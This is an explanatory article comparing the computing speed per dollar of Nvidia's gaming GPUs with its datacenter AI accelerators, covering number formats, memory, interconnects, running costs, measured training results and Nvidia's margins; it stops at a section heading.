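# The price-performance gap between gaming GPUs and datacenter AI accelerators

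## How much more computing does a dollar buy on a gaming card?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Chipmakers designed the first ones to draw images for video games. Neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, need the same bulk arithmetic, and over the 2010s GPUs became the standard hardware for training and running them. Nvidia, the largest maker, now sells GPUs in two product lines. GeForce cards go into desktop PCs and are sold in shops to anyone. Datacenter chips such as the V100, A100, H100 and B200 go into servers, and the buyers are mostly cloud providers, AI companies and research institutes. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, likewise sells Radeon cards for gamers and Instinct accelerators for servers.

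Datacenter chips cost far more than gaming cards. The GeForce RTX 4090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, launched at $1,599, according to CodeSOTA's *RTX 4090. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026). An H100, from the same year, cost about $30,000 in 2023, by an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. The H100 is not proportionally faster, and in one common number format it is slower. The gaming card therefore provides more peak computing speed per dollar, by a factor of about 23 in that format and about 3 in another. This factor is the price-performance gap.

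### Measuring speed

Chipmakers state speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. A GPU does trillions of these each second, so the usual unit is the TFLOP/s, one trillion FLOP/s. Specification sheets give the peak speed. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 general-purpose cores, each core can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 2.52 billion cycles per second. Multiplying the number of cores by two operations per cycle and by the clock speed gives 82.6 TFLOP/s, the figure in Nvidia's documents. Real programs run well below the peak. AI training typically reaches 20% to 70% of it, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), partly because the cores spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

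The peak also depends on the number format. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits. FP16 uses 16, which makes each number less precise but lets a chip do more operations in the same area and hold twice as many numbers in the same memory. Neural networks work well despite the lower precision, and AI developers have moved steadily towards shorter formats.

Since 2017 Nvidia's chips have also contained tensor cores. An ordinary core works on individual numbers, while a tensor core multiplies two small matrices (grids of numbers) and adds the result to a running total in a single instruction, according to Nvidia's developer material. It can do little else, but neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. Epoch AI found that, on average across the AI chips in its 2023 dataset, FP16 on tensor cores ran about 8 times as fast as FP32 on the same chip's ordinary cores.

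### Finding a price

A gaming card's price can mean either the launch price that Nvidia announces or the transaction price, which is what shops charge. The transaction price depends on the market and may be higher or lower than the launch price.

Datacenter chips generally have no public launch price. In mid-2020, the trade publication The Next Platform noted that Nvidia does not give out such prices, so it asked resellers and system builders what an A100 cost. The main version of the A100 is a module (in a format called SXM) that plugs into a special server board, so the publication took the price of a whole server and subtracted everything else, which left about $10,000 per chip. Its best guess for the version on a standard plug-in card was $8,500.

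Even a good estimate of price-performance goes out of date as prices change. IBM initially charged $11,500 for a V100 in late 2017. The Next Platform estimated that demand then pushed the street price towards $15,000. By mid-2020, it had fallen to about $7,500.

Epoch AI assigns most chips one representative price, based on reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of known orders. Because the H100 sold for so long, it has a separate price for each year: $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The data behind Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists $25,000 for the third quarter of 2022, when the first few thousand shipped. Actual prices also vary with the customer and the size of the order. In any calculation of the gap, the datacenter chip's price is therefore less certain than the gaming card's launch price.

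### The RTX 4090 against the H100

Nvidia's white paper on the Ada architecture, the design behind the RTX 4090, lists the card at 82.6 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 165.2 in tensor FP16. For the SXM version of the H100, Nvidia's product page lists 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 1,979 in tensor FP16. The 1,979 needs halving, for a reason that comes up below, which leaves 989. With the launch price for the card and the 2023 estimate for the H100, the gap is:

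FP32: (82.6 / 1,599) ÷ (67 / 30,000) = 23.1

Tensor FP16: (165.2 / 1,599) ÷ (989 / 30,000) = 3.1

The H100 costs 18.8 times as much as the RTX 4090 in both lines, but their relative speed changes. In FP32 the RTX 4090 is about 23% faster, so its advantage per dollar is even larger than the price ratio. In tensor FP16 the H100 is 6 times as fast, which cancels most of the price difference. Going from FP32 to tensor FP16 multiplies the H100's speed by about 15 and the RTX 4090's by exactly 2. Nvidia designed the H100 around matrix multiplication in short formats, so a comparison in FP32 leaves out the part of the chip that its buyers mostly pay for.

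For AI work, the relevant ratio is 3.1, because hardly anyone buys an H100 to train neural networks in plain FP32. The ratio of 23 is fair for software that cannot use tensor cores, such as some scientific simulations.

Uncertainty about the H100's price affects the gap much less than the choice of number format does. If an H100 costs $25,000, the gaming card's advantage in computing per dollar falls to a factor of 19 in FP32 and 2.6 in tensor FP16.

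### Figures that do not belong in the comparison

The white paper lists two tensor FP16 speeds for the RTX 4090, 165.2 and 330.3 TFLOP/s. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum. The tensor core multiplies pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds each result to a running total, which it can keep in 32 bits (the slower speed) or 16 bits (the faster one). FP16 holds only about three significant decimal digits, so once a 16-bit total reaches 2,048, adding more 1s one at a time leaves it unchanged. For this reason, training normally keeps the total in FP32, which is called FP32 accumulation.

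GeForce cards run tensor FP16 operations at half speed when accumulating in FP32. Nvidia's datacenter chips run them at full speed, and the H100's single tensor FP16 figure already applies to FP32 accumulation. The hardware did not require this limit on gaming cards, at least in the generation before the RTX 4090. The GeForce RTX 3090 Ti and the A40, a server card, use the same GA102 chip and have the same 10,752 ordinary cores and 336 tensor cores. With FP32 accumulation, the 3090 Ti reaches 80 TFLOP/s in tensor FP16, and the A40 reaches 149.7.

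Sparsity accounts for another factor of two. Recent tensor cores can skip half of the multiplications if two out of every four neighbouring values in a matrix are zero. Lockwood lists this pattern as "2:4 structured sparsity" in reference notes on the B200. Nvidia quotes double the speed for matrices that have it. But a network has it only if its developers have pruned the network to fit, so the dense figure, which assumes no skipping, is the safer basis. The H100's 1,979 is a sparse figure, while Epoch AI, which uses dense figures, puts the same chip at about 990.

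Mixing dense and sparse figures can produce widely different price-performance gaps, none of which a buyer could observe. Comparing the RTX 4090's dense 165.2 with the H100's sparse 1,979 shrinks the gap to 1.6. Comparing the card's largest FP16 figure, 660.6 (sparse, with FP16 accumulation), with the H100's dense 989 widens it to 12.5.

Advertising makes this error easy to make. Nvidia's product page *GeForce RTX 5090* lists "3352 AI TOPS" (trillions of operations per second) for that card, the successor to the RTX 4090. That figure is for sparse operations in FP4, a 4-bit format, and is 16 times the card's dense FP16 tensor speed with FP32 accumulation.

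Nvidia's own documents also sometimes give conflicting figures. For FP8, an 8-bit format, the Ada white paper lists the RTX 4090 at 660.6 dense TFLOP/s with FP32 accumulation. The later white paper on Blackwell, the architecture of the RTX 5090, lists 330.3 for the same card in the same mode. The later figure is probably a correction, since it fits the half-speed pattern in FP16. With it, the RTX 4090 delivers 3.1 times as much FP8 throughput per dollar as the H100, compared with 6.3 times using the earlier figure.

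### Other generations, and the prices of 2026

The same calculation works for the previous and next generations. The speeds of the RTX 3090 and RTX 5090 come from the Blackwell white paper. Nvidia launched the RTX 3090 at $1,499 in 2020. The RTX 5090 launched at $1,999, according to a TechSpot report on its later price rises. Nvidia rates the A100 at 19.5 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 312 TFLOP/s in dense tensor FP16, and the $10,000 price used for it comes from The Next Platform.

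Nvidia's published totals for a board of eight B200s work out to 75 TFLOP/s per chip in FP32, and Lenovo Press lists 2,250 TFLOP/s per chip in dense tensor FP16. The nearest guide to the B200's price is Epoch AI's estimate for the GB200, which combines a version of the same GPU with Nvidia's own processor. Epoch AI puts the GB200's performance per dollar at 1.76 times that of an H100 at $26,000. The GB200 version is rated at 2,500 TFLOP/s per GPU, about 2.5 times the H100, so the ratio implies a price of roughly $37,000.

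| Gaming card | Datacenter chip | FP32 speeds (TFLOP/s) | Dense tensor FP16 speeds (TFLOP/s) | Gap in FP32 | Gap in tensor FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090, $1,499 | A100, $10,000 | 35.6 and 19.5 | 71.2 and 312 | 12 | 1.5 |
| RTX 4090, $1,599 | H100, $30,000 | 82.6 and 67 | 165.2 and 989 | 23 | 3.1 |
| RTX 5090, $1,999 (launch) | B200, $37,000 | 104.8 and 75 | 209.5 and 2,250 | 26 | 1.7 |
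| RTX 5090, $6,599 (street, November 2026) | B200, $37,000 | 104.8 and 75 | 209.5 and 2,250 | 7.8 | 0.5 |

At launch prices, the gap in tensor FP16 speed per dollar doubled and then fell most of the way back, because gaming and datacenter GPUs made their biggest gains in different generations. The RTX 4090 had 132% more FP32 speed than the RTX 3090 for only $100 more, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*. The H100 was about three times as fast as the A100 in tensor FP16, but it also cost about three times as much. In the next generation, the RTX 5090 was 27% faster than the 4090 and cost 25% more, so its speed per dollar barely changed, while the B200 more than doubled the H100's tensor speed for perhaps a quarter more money.

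The FP32 gap widened throughout. Between the H100 and the B200 Nvidia raised FP32 speed by only 12%.

These gaps are uncertain because the datacenter prices are uncertain. With Epoch AI's later figure of $12,000 for the A100, the first tensor gap becomes 1.8. The B200 estimate is even less certain because it uses the price of a slightly different product.

The last row of the table uses a price of $6,599 because few people could buy an RTX 5090 for $1,999 in 2026. A worldwide memory shortage had made the memory on graphics cards more expensive, and in July Nvidia raised its prices to the companies that build the cards, Windows Central (2026) reported. By early September the RTX 5090 sold for around $4,900 to $5,090 in the United States, 41% more than in February by TechSpot's count. Prices for graphics cards as a whole then rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are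 Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. In October the RTX 5090 was in severe shortage and priced at $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. On November 8 Amazon had an Asus model for $7,679.80, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP*. A week later the retailer Newegg had the card in stock again from $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

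With the RTX 5090 at $6,599, a dollar buys nearly twice as much peak tensor FP16 speed on the B200. The break-even price for the RTX 5090 is about $3,450. TechSpot's percentages put the card at almost exactly that level in February 2026, so at street prices the gaming card had already lost its tensor FP16 advantage by the spring. In FP32, it still offers nearly 8 times as much peak speed per dollar as the B200.

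The comparison in that row is somewhat lopsided because it sets a shop price from a shortage against an older estimate of what large customers paid for B200s. Datacenter prices may have risen too, but they would have had to reach about $71,000 per chip to bring the tensor gap back to 1. Windows Central found a complete HP desktop with an RTX 5090 for $4,389.99, less than the card alone cost, but even at that price the gap is only about 0.8. The shortage may also be passing. Schilling's *GeForce RTX 5090*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, reports that RTX 5090 prices were falling again around the end of November.

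### Epoch AI's finding of 2023

Three pairs of flagship products are a small sample, but Epoch AI made a broader comparison in 2023. It compared 1,948 general GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 with 47 machine learning (ML) accelerators that researchers had commonly used in notable AI experiments. Where a release price existed, Epoch AI adjusted it for inflation and spread it over an assumed two-year working life. For chips available only for rent, it estimated the cost from Google Cloud's rental prices, assuming a 40% profit margin for the cloud provider. It then divided each chip's FP32 speed by its cost and found that ML GPUs have historically offered less FP32 performance per dollar than other GPUs.

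The finding agrees in direction with the table above, but Epoch AI sorts hardware by use rather than into gaming cards and datacenter chips. Its current dataset counts a chip as ML hardware if it has trained a notable model or if a major cloud company rents it out for such work. Some gaming cards qualify, which probably raises the ML group's average. If so, the finding understates the difference between gaming cards and true datacenter chips in FP32.

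Epoch AI offered two reasons for the result and described both as speculation. The first is that FP32 figures ignore tensor cores and shorter number formats, so they understate the performance of chips that specialise in them. Changing the format alone shrinks the gap between the RTX 4090 and the H100 by a factor of about 7, from 23 to about 3. The second is that large training runs also depend on memory and fast links between chips, and speed per dollar doesn't measure either. A gaming card can therefore look like the better purchase on its own and still be a poor choice for a large cluster. This second reason must explain at least some of the remaining factor of 3, and Nvidia's margin may also account for part of it.

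In the same work, changing the number format reverses the ranking of two gaming cards. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX had the best FP32 speed per dollar of any chip in the ML dataset, at about 4.2 billion billion operations per dollar over its two-year life. That is roughly 67 billion FLOP/s per dollar, against about 52 billion for the RTX 4090 at its launch price, though the inflation adjustment makes this only a rough comparison. In INT4, a format of 4-bit whole numbers, the RTX 4090 was about 10 times better than the Radeon. Its tensor cores run INT4 at 16 times its own FP32 speed.

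Epoch AI called INT4 common in training, which seems too strong, since elsewhere in the same text it associates integer formats with running finished models. The reversal doesn't depend on that claim. Both chips in the example are gaming cards at consumer prices, so the format can change which chip looks like the better buy even when no datacenter chip is being compared.

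## What does a datacenter chip offer that FLOP/s per dollar leaves out?

A datacenter chip has more and faster memory than a gaming card, and far faster links to other chips. It also needs less electricity and fewer servers for the same amount of computing.

### Memory

A GPU stores the network it is running in its own memory, next to the processor. The memory's capacity is how much data it holds, and its bandwidth is how much data the processor can read from it per second. Gaming cards use GDDR, a type of memory made for graphics. The leading datacenter chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has a much wider connection to the processor but costs more, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

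The RTX 4090 has 24 GB of GDDR memory. Its memory bus has 384 lines, each carrying 21 billion bits per second, for a total bandwidth of 1,008 GB/s. Nvidia lists the H100 with 80 GB of HBM and a bandwidth of 3,350 GB/s. The H100 therefore has about 3.3 times the memory capacity and bandwidth, at 18.8 times the price. Per dollar, the RTX 4090 has 5.6 times as much of both, which is larger than its 3.1-fold advantage in tensor FP16 throughput.

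The H100's advantage is that each chip has a lot of memory. A language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns in training) takes up 140 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. Two H100s can hold it with 20 GB left over for the text the model is processing. Six RTX 4090s would have only 4 GB left over, so a real system would need seven or eight. Even eight cost only about $12,800, compared with $60,000 for the two H100s.

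The table adds two newer chips, with figures from *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training a language model cheaply with RTX 5090s.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Chips needed to hold 140 GB | Fastest link (both directions combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 6 | 64 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 5 | 128 GB/s |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2 | 900 GB/s |
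| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 1 (1 GB to spare) | 900 GB/s |

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual method needs 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would therefore need 1,120 GB, enough to fill 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s, before counting intermediate results.

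Splitting a model over many cards can also slow it down. To generate one token (a word or part of a word), the processors must read every parameter once. If each of the six RTX 4090s holds a different group of layers, the cards work one after another. Reading 140 GB at 1,008 GB/s then takes 0.14 seconds, so a single user gets at most 7 tokens per second. Two H100s arranged the same way could reach 24. Alternatively, the cards can split every layer and read their shares at the same time. This raises the limits to 43 tokens per second for the RTX 4090s and 48 for the H100s, but the chips must combine their partial results in every layer before they can continue. How close they get to those limits depends on the links between them.

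When a processor serves many users at once, it can read a parameter once and use it for everyone's next token, so it does more computing per byte. The H100 can do about 295 tensor FP16 operations for each byte it reads, and the RTX 4090 about 164. The gaming card has more bandwidth relative to its speed, which suits it to generating text. Datacenter chips' bandwidth has been falling relative to their speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the chips' FP16 speed doubled every 1.4 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double.

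### Links between chips

The H100's NVLink connection to other GPUs carries 900 GB/s, or 450 GB/s each way. Nvidia dropped NVLink from its GeForce cards with the RTX 4090 in 2022, so RTX 4090s exchange data over PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, at 32 GB/s each way.

In data parallelism, the simplest way to train on several chips, every chip holds a copy of the network and works on different examples. After each step, the chips must average their gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter. A network with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of gradients at 2 bytes each.

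A common method arranges eight chips in a ring and cuts the 14 GB into eight pieces of 1.75 GB. In each of seven rounds, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Seven more rounds carry the finished sums around the ring. Each chip has then sent 14 pieces:

2 × (7/8) × 14 GB = 24.5 GB

This takes about 0.05 seconds at 450 GB/s and 0.77 seconds at 32 GB/s.

Gaming cards often don't reach even the PCIe speed. Nvidia's standard driver blocks direct transfers between them, so the data must pass through the server's main memory. Luo, Cui and colleagues tested eight RTX 5090s, whose newer PCIe link has a nominal speed of 64 GB/s each way, and measured 14.75 GB/s in this kind of exchange. At that speed, the example takes 1.7 seconds. With a modified driver they reached 27.34 GB/s, which would cut the time to 0.9 seconds.

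The slowdown from exchanging gradients depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If an RTX 4090 processes 16,384 tokens per step at half its peak speed, it computes for 8.3 seconds, and a 0.77-second exchange adds 9%. If it processes only 2,048 tokens, it computes for about 1 second, and the same exchange adds 74%. For H100s with NVLink, the corresponding figures are 4% and 31%. Good software can reduce this delay by sending gradients while the chips are still computing.

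Exchanging gradients between chips slows large training runs the most, because developers divide each step among more chips to finish sooner. Each chip then has less to compute but about as much data to exchange. When Luo, Cui and colleagues increased the number of RTX 5090s from 24 to 96 and kept the step the same size, the speed of each card fell from 238 to 192 TFLOP/s. They attribute part of the drop to the gradient exchange.

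Cards exchange even more data when the model doesn't fit on one card. One common solution splits the parameters across all the cards and gathers them again for every layer. Luo, Gao and colleagues cite an earlier study in which this took about 70% of training time on servers with gaming cards.

Slow links barely affect a model small enough to fit on a single card, because an operator can put a full copy on every card and answer many independent requests without the cards communicating. Fast links matter more when serving a large model quickly. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that the fastest efficient setup for Llama 3 70B, stored at 1 byte per parameter, uses about 24 H100s to reach 152 tokens per second. The parameters alone would fit on one H100, so the other 23 mainly add speed, and they only help if the links are fast enough.

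### Electricity, servers and space

Six RTX 4090s have about the same peak tensor FP16 speed as one H100 (991 versus 989 TFLOP/s), and they cost $9,594, compared with $30,000 for the H100. But they draw 2,700 W at full load, while the H100 draws up to 700 W.

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training language models with RTX 4090s, uses an industrial electricity price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for four years of continuous use costs $9,461 for the six gaming cards, almost as much as the cards themselves, and $2,453 for the H100.

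The chips also need servers. Sun and colleagues put a server with eight RTX 4090s at $30,000, so six cards and their share of the server cost $22,500. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) prices a server with eight H100s at $350,000, or $43,750 per chip. That paper argues for a rival chip, so its H100 price may be high, which would make the gaming cards look better by comparison.

| Costs included | Six RTX 4090s | One H100 | H100 cost divided by RTX 4090 cost |
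|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $9,594 | $30,000 | 3.1 |
| Chips and electricity | $19,055 | $32,453 | 1.7 |
| Chips, electricity and servers | $31,961 | $46,203 | 1.4 |

Most of the gap of 3.1 disappears, but the result is sensitive to how heavily the chips are used. If they draw only half their maximum power on average, the last ratio is about 1.65.

Space, cooling and networking narrow the gap further. The remaining difference is about $14,200 over four years, and the six gaming cards draw 2 kW more than the H100, so an extra cost of about $150 per kilowatt per month would cancel the advantage. A university with a spare machine room may pay much less, but a company renting space in a commercial datacenter could well pay more. The gaming cards also fill three quarters of a server where the H100 fills an eighth, so they need more network equipment for the same computing.

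Sun and colleagues made a similar comparison with the older A100 and estimated that its lower electricity use would take about 24 years to make up for its higher purchase price. With the figures above, the H100 would need about 12 years. That is still longer than anyone is likely to keep either chip, so electricity savings alone don't make the H100 cheaper.

This calculation uses the RTX 4090's launch price. At November 2026 street prices, the RTX 5090 no longer beats the B200 on tensor FP16 FLOP/s per dollar, even before counting these running costs.

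### Error correction, cooling and failures

Bits in memory occasionally flip by accident. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the hardware find and repair these errors, which matters more when thousands of chips work on the same job for weeks. Nvidia advertises it on server cards such as the L40, but IT Creations' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 GPU*, a reseller's product page, lists that gaming card as supporting it too.

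Cooling is a clearer difference. The L40 uses the same chip design as the RTX 4090, but Nvidia limits it to 300 W and leaves out the fans, because the server blows air through it. The RTX 4090 draws 450 W and has its own fans, which suit a roomy desktop case better than a server with eight cards side by side.

There is less evidence on reliability. Sun and colleagues estimate that hardware failures would waste less than 5% of the time on a cluster of a thousand RTX 4090s. They base this on a cluster of a thousand A100s that had a failure about every 12 hours, and on methods that restart training within a few minutes. The estimate leaves some room for error, because if each restart takes five minutes, the RTX 4090s could fail seven times as often as the A100s before they wasted 5% of the time. But the estimate does not come from measuring how often gaming cards fail under constant load.

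### Measured training costs

With the right software, gaming cards can keep most of their price advantage in training. Sun and colleagues compared 64 RTX 4090s with 32 A100s on Llama models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. Their system assigns each card a group of layers, so the cards only need to pass along intermediate results. It also cuts each training example into slices, which reduces how much each card must store at once.

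The two clusters took about the same time per step: 5.85 seconds on the RTX 4090s and 6.13 on the A100s for the 13-billion-parameter model. The RTX 4090 servers cost $240,000 in total and the A100 servers $600,000, so the RTX 4090 servers did about 2.6 times as much training per dollar of hardware on that model, and 2.4 times as much on the largest model.

These results are close to what you would expect from peak speeds. At the same server prices, the RTX 4090 has 2.65 times the A100's peak tensor FP16 speed per dollar with FP32 accumulation, as used in the experiment. On the 13-billion-parameter model, both chips ran at about 70% of their peak speeds. On the 34-billion-parameter model, the RTX 4090 fell to 61% while the A100 stayed at 69%, so the gaming card's smaller memory and slower links had begun to slow it down.

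Luo, Gao and colleagues found a similar advantage in fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data. They rented a server with eight RTX 4090s for $2.32 an hour and compared it with an $8.16-an-hour server with eight A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China. Their software, RoundPipe, keeps the model in the server's main memory and sends each group of layers to the next card in turn.

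With RoundPipe, the RTX 4090s reached at least 76% of the speed that existing software achieved on the A800s, on models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. At those rents, the RTX 4090s processed at least 2.7 times as many tokens per dollar. RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 47% faster, so if both servers use it, the advantage could be as low as about 1.8 times. RoundPipe used up to 752 GB of main memory for the 32-billion-parameter model, which is expensive during a memory shortage.

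Software made a large difference in these tests. On the same RTX 4090s, RoundPipe was 1.48 to 2.16 times as fast as the best existing system for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Schultheis and Alistarh (*LLMQ*, 2025) also wrote special software to train a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s, and kept the cards at about 50% of their peak speed.

Without such work, gaming cards can perform very badly. In *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a method that updates one block of a network's parameters at a time. It cut the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model to about 33% of the conventional cost on A100 and A800 clusters, and to about 2.6% on RTX 4090 clusters. The much larger saving on the gaming cards suggests that conventional training was extremely inefficient on them.

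How each chip is priced can matter as much as the software. Luo, Cui and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens for about $6,900, and calculated that the RTX 5090 has about 2.7 times the H200's peak tensor speed per dollar. But they priced the RTX 5090 at $0.31 an hour by spreading their own hardware and electricity costs over five years, while they priced the H200 at a retail rental rate of $4.00 an hour, which includes the cloud company's overheads and profit.

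Spreading the price of the $350,000 H100 server over the same five years and adding electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour gives about $1.07 per chip-hour. The H100 has the same tensor speed as the H200, so at that cost it would provide about 1.4 times as much peak 16-bit speed per dollar as the RTX 5090. The comparison is rough because the two server prices come from different sources, but it puts the claimed advantage in doubt. The training run is still good evidence that RTX 5090s can train a small model efficiently, because its first stage, on 24 cards, ran at about 73% of peak.

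### Measured inference costs

Gaming cards should be well suited to generating text with a small model, since each card can work alone and bandwidth matters more than peak speed. Dborin's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* reports a test of this by Doubleword, which develops software for cheap, non-urgent inference. The test ran a 0.6-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s and on one H100, which cost almost exactly as much to rent as the four cards together.

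With 500 requests at once, the RTX 4090s generated 23,600 tokens per second and the H100 13,800. That works out to $0.024 per million output tokens on the RTX 4090s and $0.039 on the H100, so the H100's output cost about 1.6 times as much, less than the factor of 2 in the article's title. For a single request, the H100 was slightly faster, taking 2.0 seconds against 2.3.

Together, the four gaming cards had two thirds of the H100's peak tensor FP16 speed but 20% more memory bandwidth. The extra bandwidth explains only part of their 71% lead in tokens. The model was probably so small that fixed delays in the software kept the H100 from using its full speed, in which case the gaming cards' advantage would shrink with a larger model.

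Buying an H100 costs 18.8 times as much as buying an RTX 4090 at launch price, but renting one in this test cost only 4 times as much. Rent covers electricity, servers and space as well as the chip, and those costs make up a larger share of the rent for the cheaper card. A renter therefore gets much less of the gaming card's price advantage than an owner with cheap power and space.

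## How much of the gap comes from Nvidia's margins and licence terms?

Nvidia keeps a much larger share of the price of a datacenter chip than of a gaming card. Rough estimates suggest that this difference accounts for most or all of the RTX 4090's threefold advantage over the H100 in tensor FP16 speed per dollar. In FP32, the RTX 4090 would still offer about six times the H100's speed per dollar after adjusting for this difference.

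### Price discrimination and damaged goods

An AI company that expects to earn money with a chip will usually pay more for it than a gamer will. Charging the two groups different prices, which is called price discrimination, only works if the AI company doesn't buy the gamer's version, so a seller may deliberately make the cheaper version worse. Economists call such a product a damaged good. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of a Sharp DVD player on which the company hid one of the controls, so that it could offer two sets of features while making nearly the same machine.

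Suppose a gamer would pay up to $1,600 for a full-featured card and an AI company up to $7,000. If we ignore production costs, the seller does best by charging $7,000 and selling one card, because two cards at $1,600 bring in only $3,200. Now suppose the seller can remove features that the gamer doesn't use. The reduced card is still worth $1,600 to the gamer, but only $3,000 to the AI company. If it costs $1,600, the company would gain $1,400 by buying it, so the full card must cost no more than $5,600 to offer the company at least the same gain. The seller then earns up to $7,200 from the two cards.

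In this example the seller earns more, the AI company pays less, and the gamer gets a card. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) notes that deliberately damaging a product can leave some people better off and nobody worse off, as it does here.

Selling a reduced card is profitable only if the missing features matter more to the buyer with more money. If the reduced card were worth 20% less to both buyers, the seller could charge only $1,280 for it and $2,680 for the full card, far less than the $7,000 from selling one card. McAfee proved more generally that selling a damaged version is unprofitable if it gives every buyer the same fraction of the full product's value.

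Nvidia's gaming cards fit the profitable pattern. Games rarely need more than 24 GB of memory or a fast link to a second card, and they make little use of tensor FP16 with FP32 accumulation, which Nvidia limits to half speed on GeForce cards. AI developers need all three. The half-speed limit is the clearest case of damage, because leaving out memory and NVLink also saves Nvidia money.

The limit on the RTX 4090's tensor speed makes the measured gap smaller. At full speed, the card would have 6.3 times the H100's tensor FP16 speed per dollar, instead of 3.1 times. Price discrimination therefore widens the gap through a high margin on the datacenter chip, but narrows it by slowing the gaming card.

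### Cards built on the same chip

The H100 and the RTX 4090 use different chip designs, so some of the price difference may come from the hardware. But Nvidia sells more expensive cards with the same chip designs as its gaming cards. The RTX 6000 Ada, for workstations, and the L40S, for servers, use the same chip design as the RTX 4090, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell uses the same one as the RTX 5090.

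The table uses Nvidia's specifications, with dense tensor speeds and FP32 accumulation. Prices for the gaming cards are launch prices. The others are approximate retail prices from before the 2026 memory shortage, and the L40S price is the least certain.

| Card | Price | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP32 (TFLOP/s) | Tensor FP16 (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | $1,599 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 82.6 | 165 |
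| RTX 6000 Ada | $6,800 | 48 GB | 960 GB/s | 91.1 | 364 |
| L40S | $8,000 | 48 GB | 864 GB/s | 91.6 | 362 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 104.8 | 210 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | $8,500 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 125 | 504 |

In both generations, the workstation card costs about 4.3 times as much as the gaming card. None of the five cards has NVLink or HBM. The more expensive cards have about 11% more active cores and at least twice as much memory as the gaming cards, but no more memory bandwidth. They also run tensor FP16 at full speed with FP32 accumulation, which explains most of their lead in that column.

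The extra memory explains only a small part of the price difference. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia pays $14 to $17 per GB for the HBM in its B200, and the GDDR memory on these cards is cheaper. Even at $17 per GB, the extra 24 GB on the RTX 6000 Ada would cost $408, or 8% of the $5,201 price difference. For the L40S, the share would be 6%. The extra 64 GB on the RTX PRO 6000, compared with the RTX 5090, would cost $1,088, or 17% of the difference.

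Nvidia would normally also want a profit on the extra memory. Its company-wide gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs, is about 75%, which means charging four times the cost. At that markup, the memory would account for 31% of the price difference for the RTX 6000 Ada and 67% for the RTX PRO 6000, but three quarters of those amounts would be margin.

Most of the price difference between the RTX 4090 and the RTX 6000 Ada is therefore price discrimination. Support and warranties also add to Nvidia's costs, but hardly by thousands of dollars per card. The RTX 4090 has 3.9 times the FP32 speed per dollar of the RTX 6000 Ada and 1.9 times the tensor FP16 speed per dollar. Nvidia can therefore create a sizeable price-performance gap between cards with the same chip design.

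### What the chips cost to make

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts Nvidia's gross margin on that chip at about 80%. The HBM costs $2,900, and assembling the processor and memory into one package costs $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the production cost.

The processor costs little to make. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, charges $17,000 for a silicon wafer 30 cm across. About 65 pieces of silicon (dies) of the B200's size fit on one wafer. If 60% of them work, each good die costs about $440, and a B200 needs two. The remaining $1,500 or so covers packages that fail their final test, the circuit board, and power supply parts.

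The RTX 4090 and H100 are made on closely related TSMC processes. If the wafer price and yield are the same, the RTX 4090's 608 mm² die costs about $320 and the H100's 814 mm² die about $450. The H100's 80 GB of HBM would add around $1,200 at $15 per GB. Together, the larger die and the HBM account for less than 5% of the $28,400 price difference, although packaging and testing add more.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the H100's gross margin above 85%. At a price of $30,000, the chip would then cost less than $4,500 to make.

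These estimates leave out research and development, which Nvidia also has to fund from its margin. A chip's software and design cost about the same however many copies Nvidia sells, so they don't explain why one buyer pays so much more than another for nearly the same card.

### A disagreement about the cause

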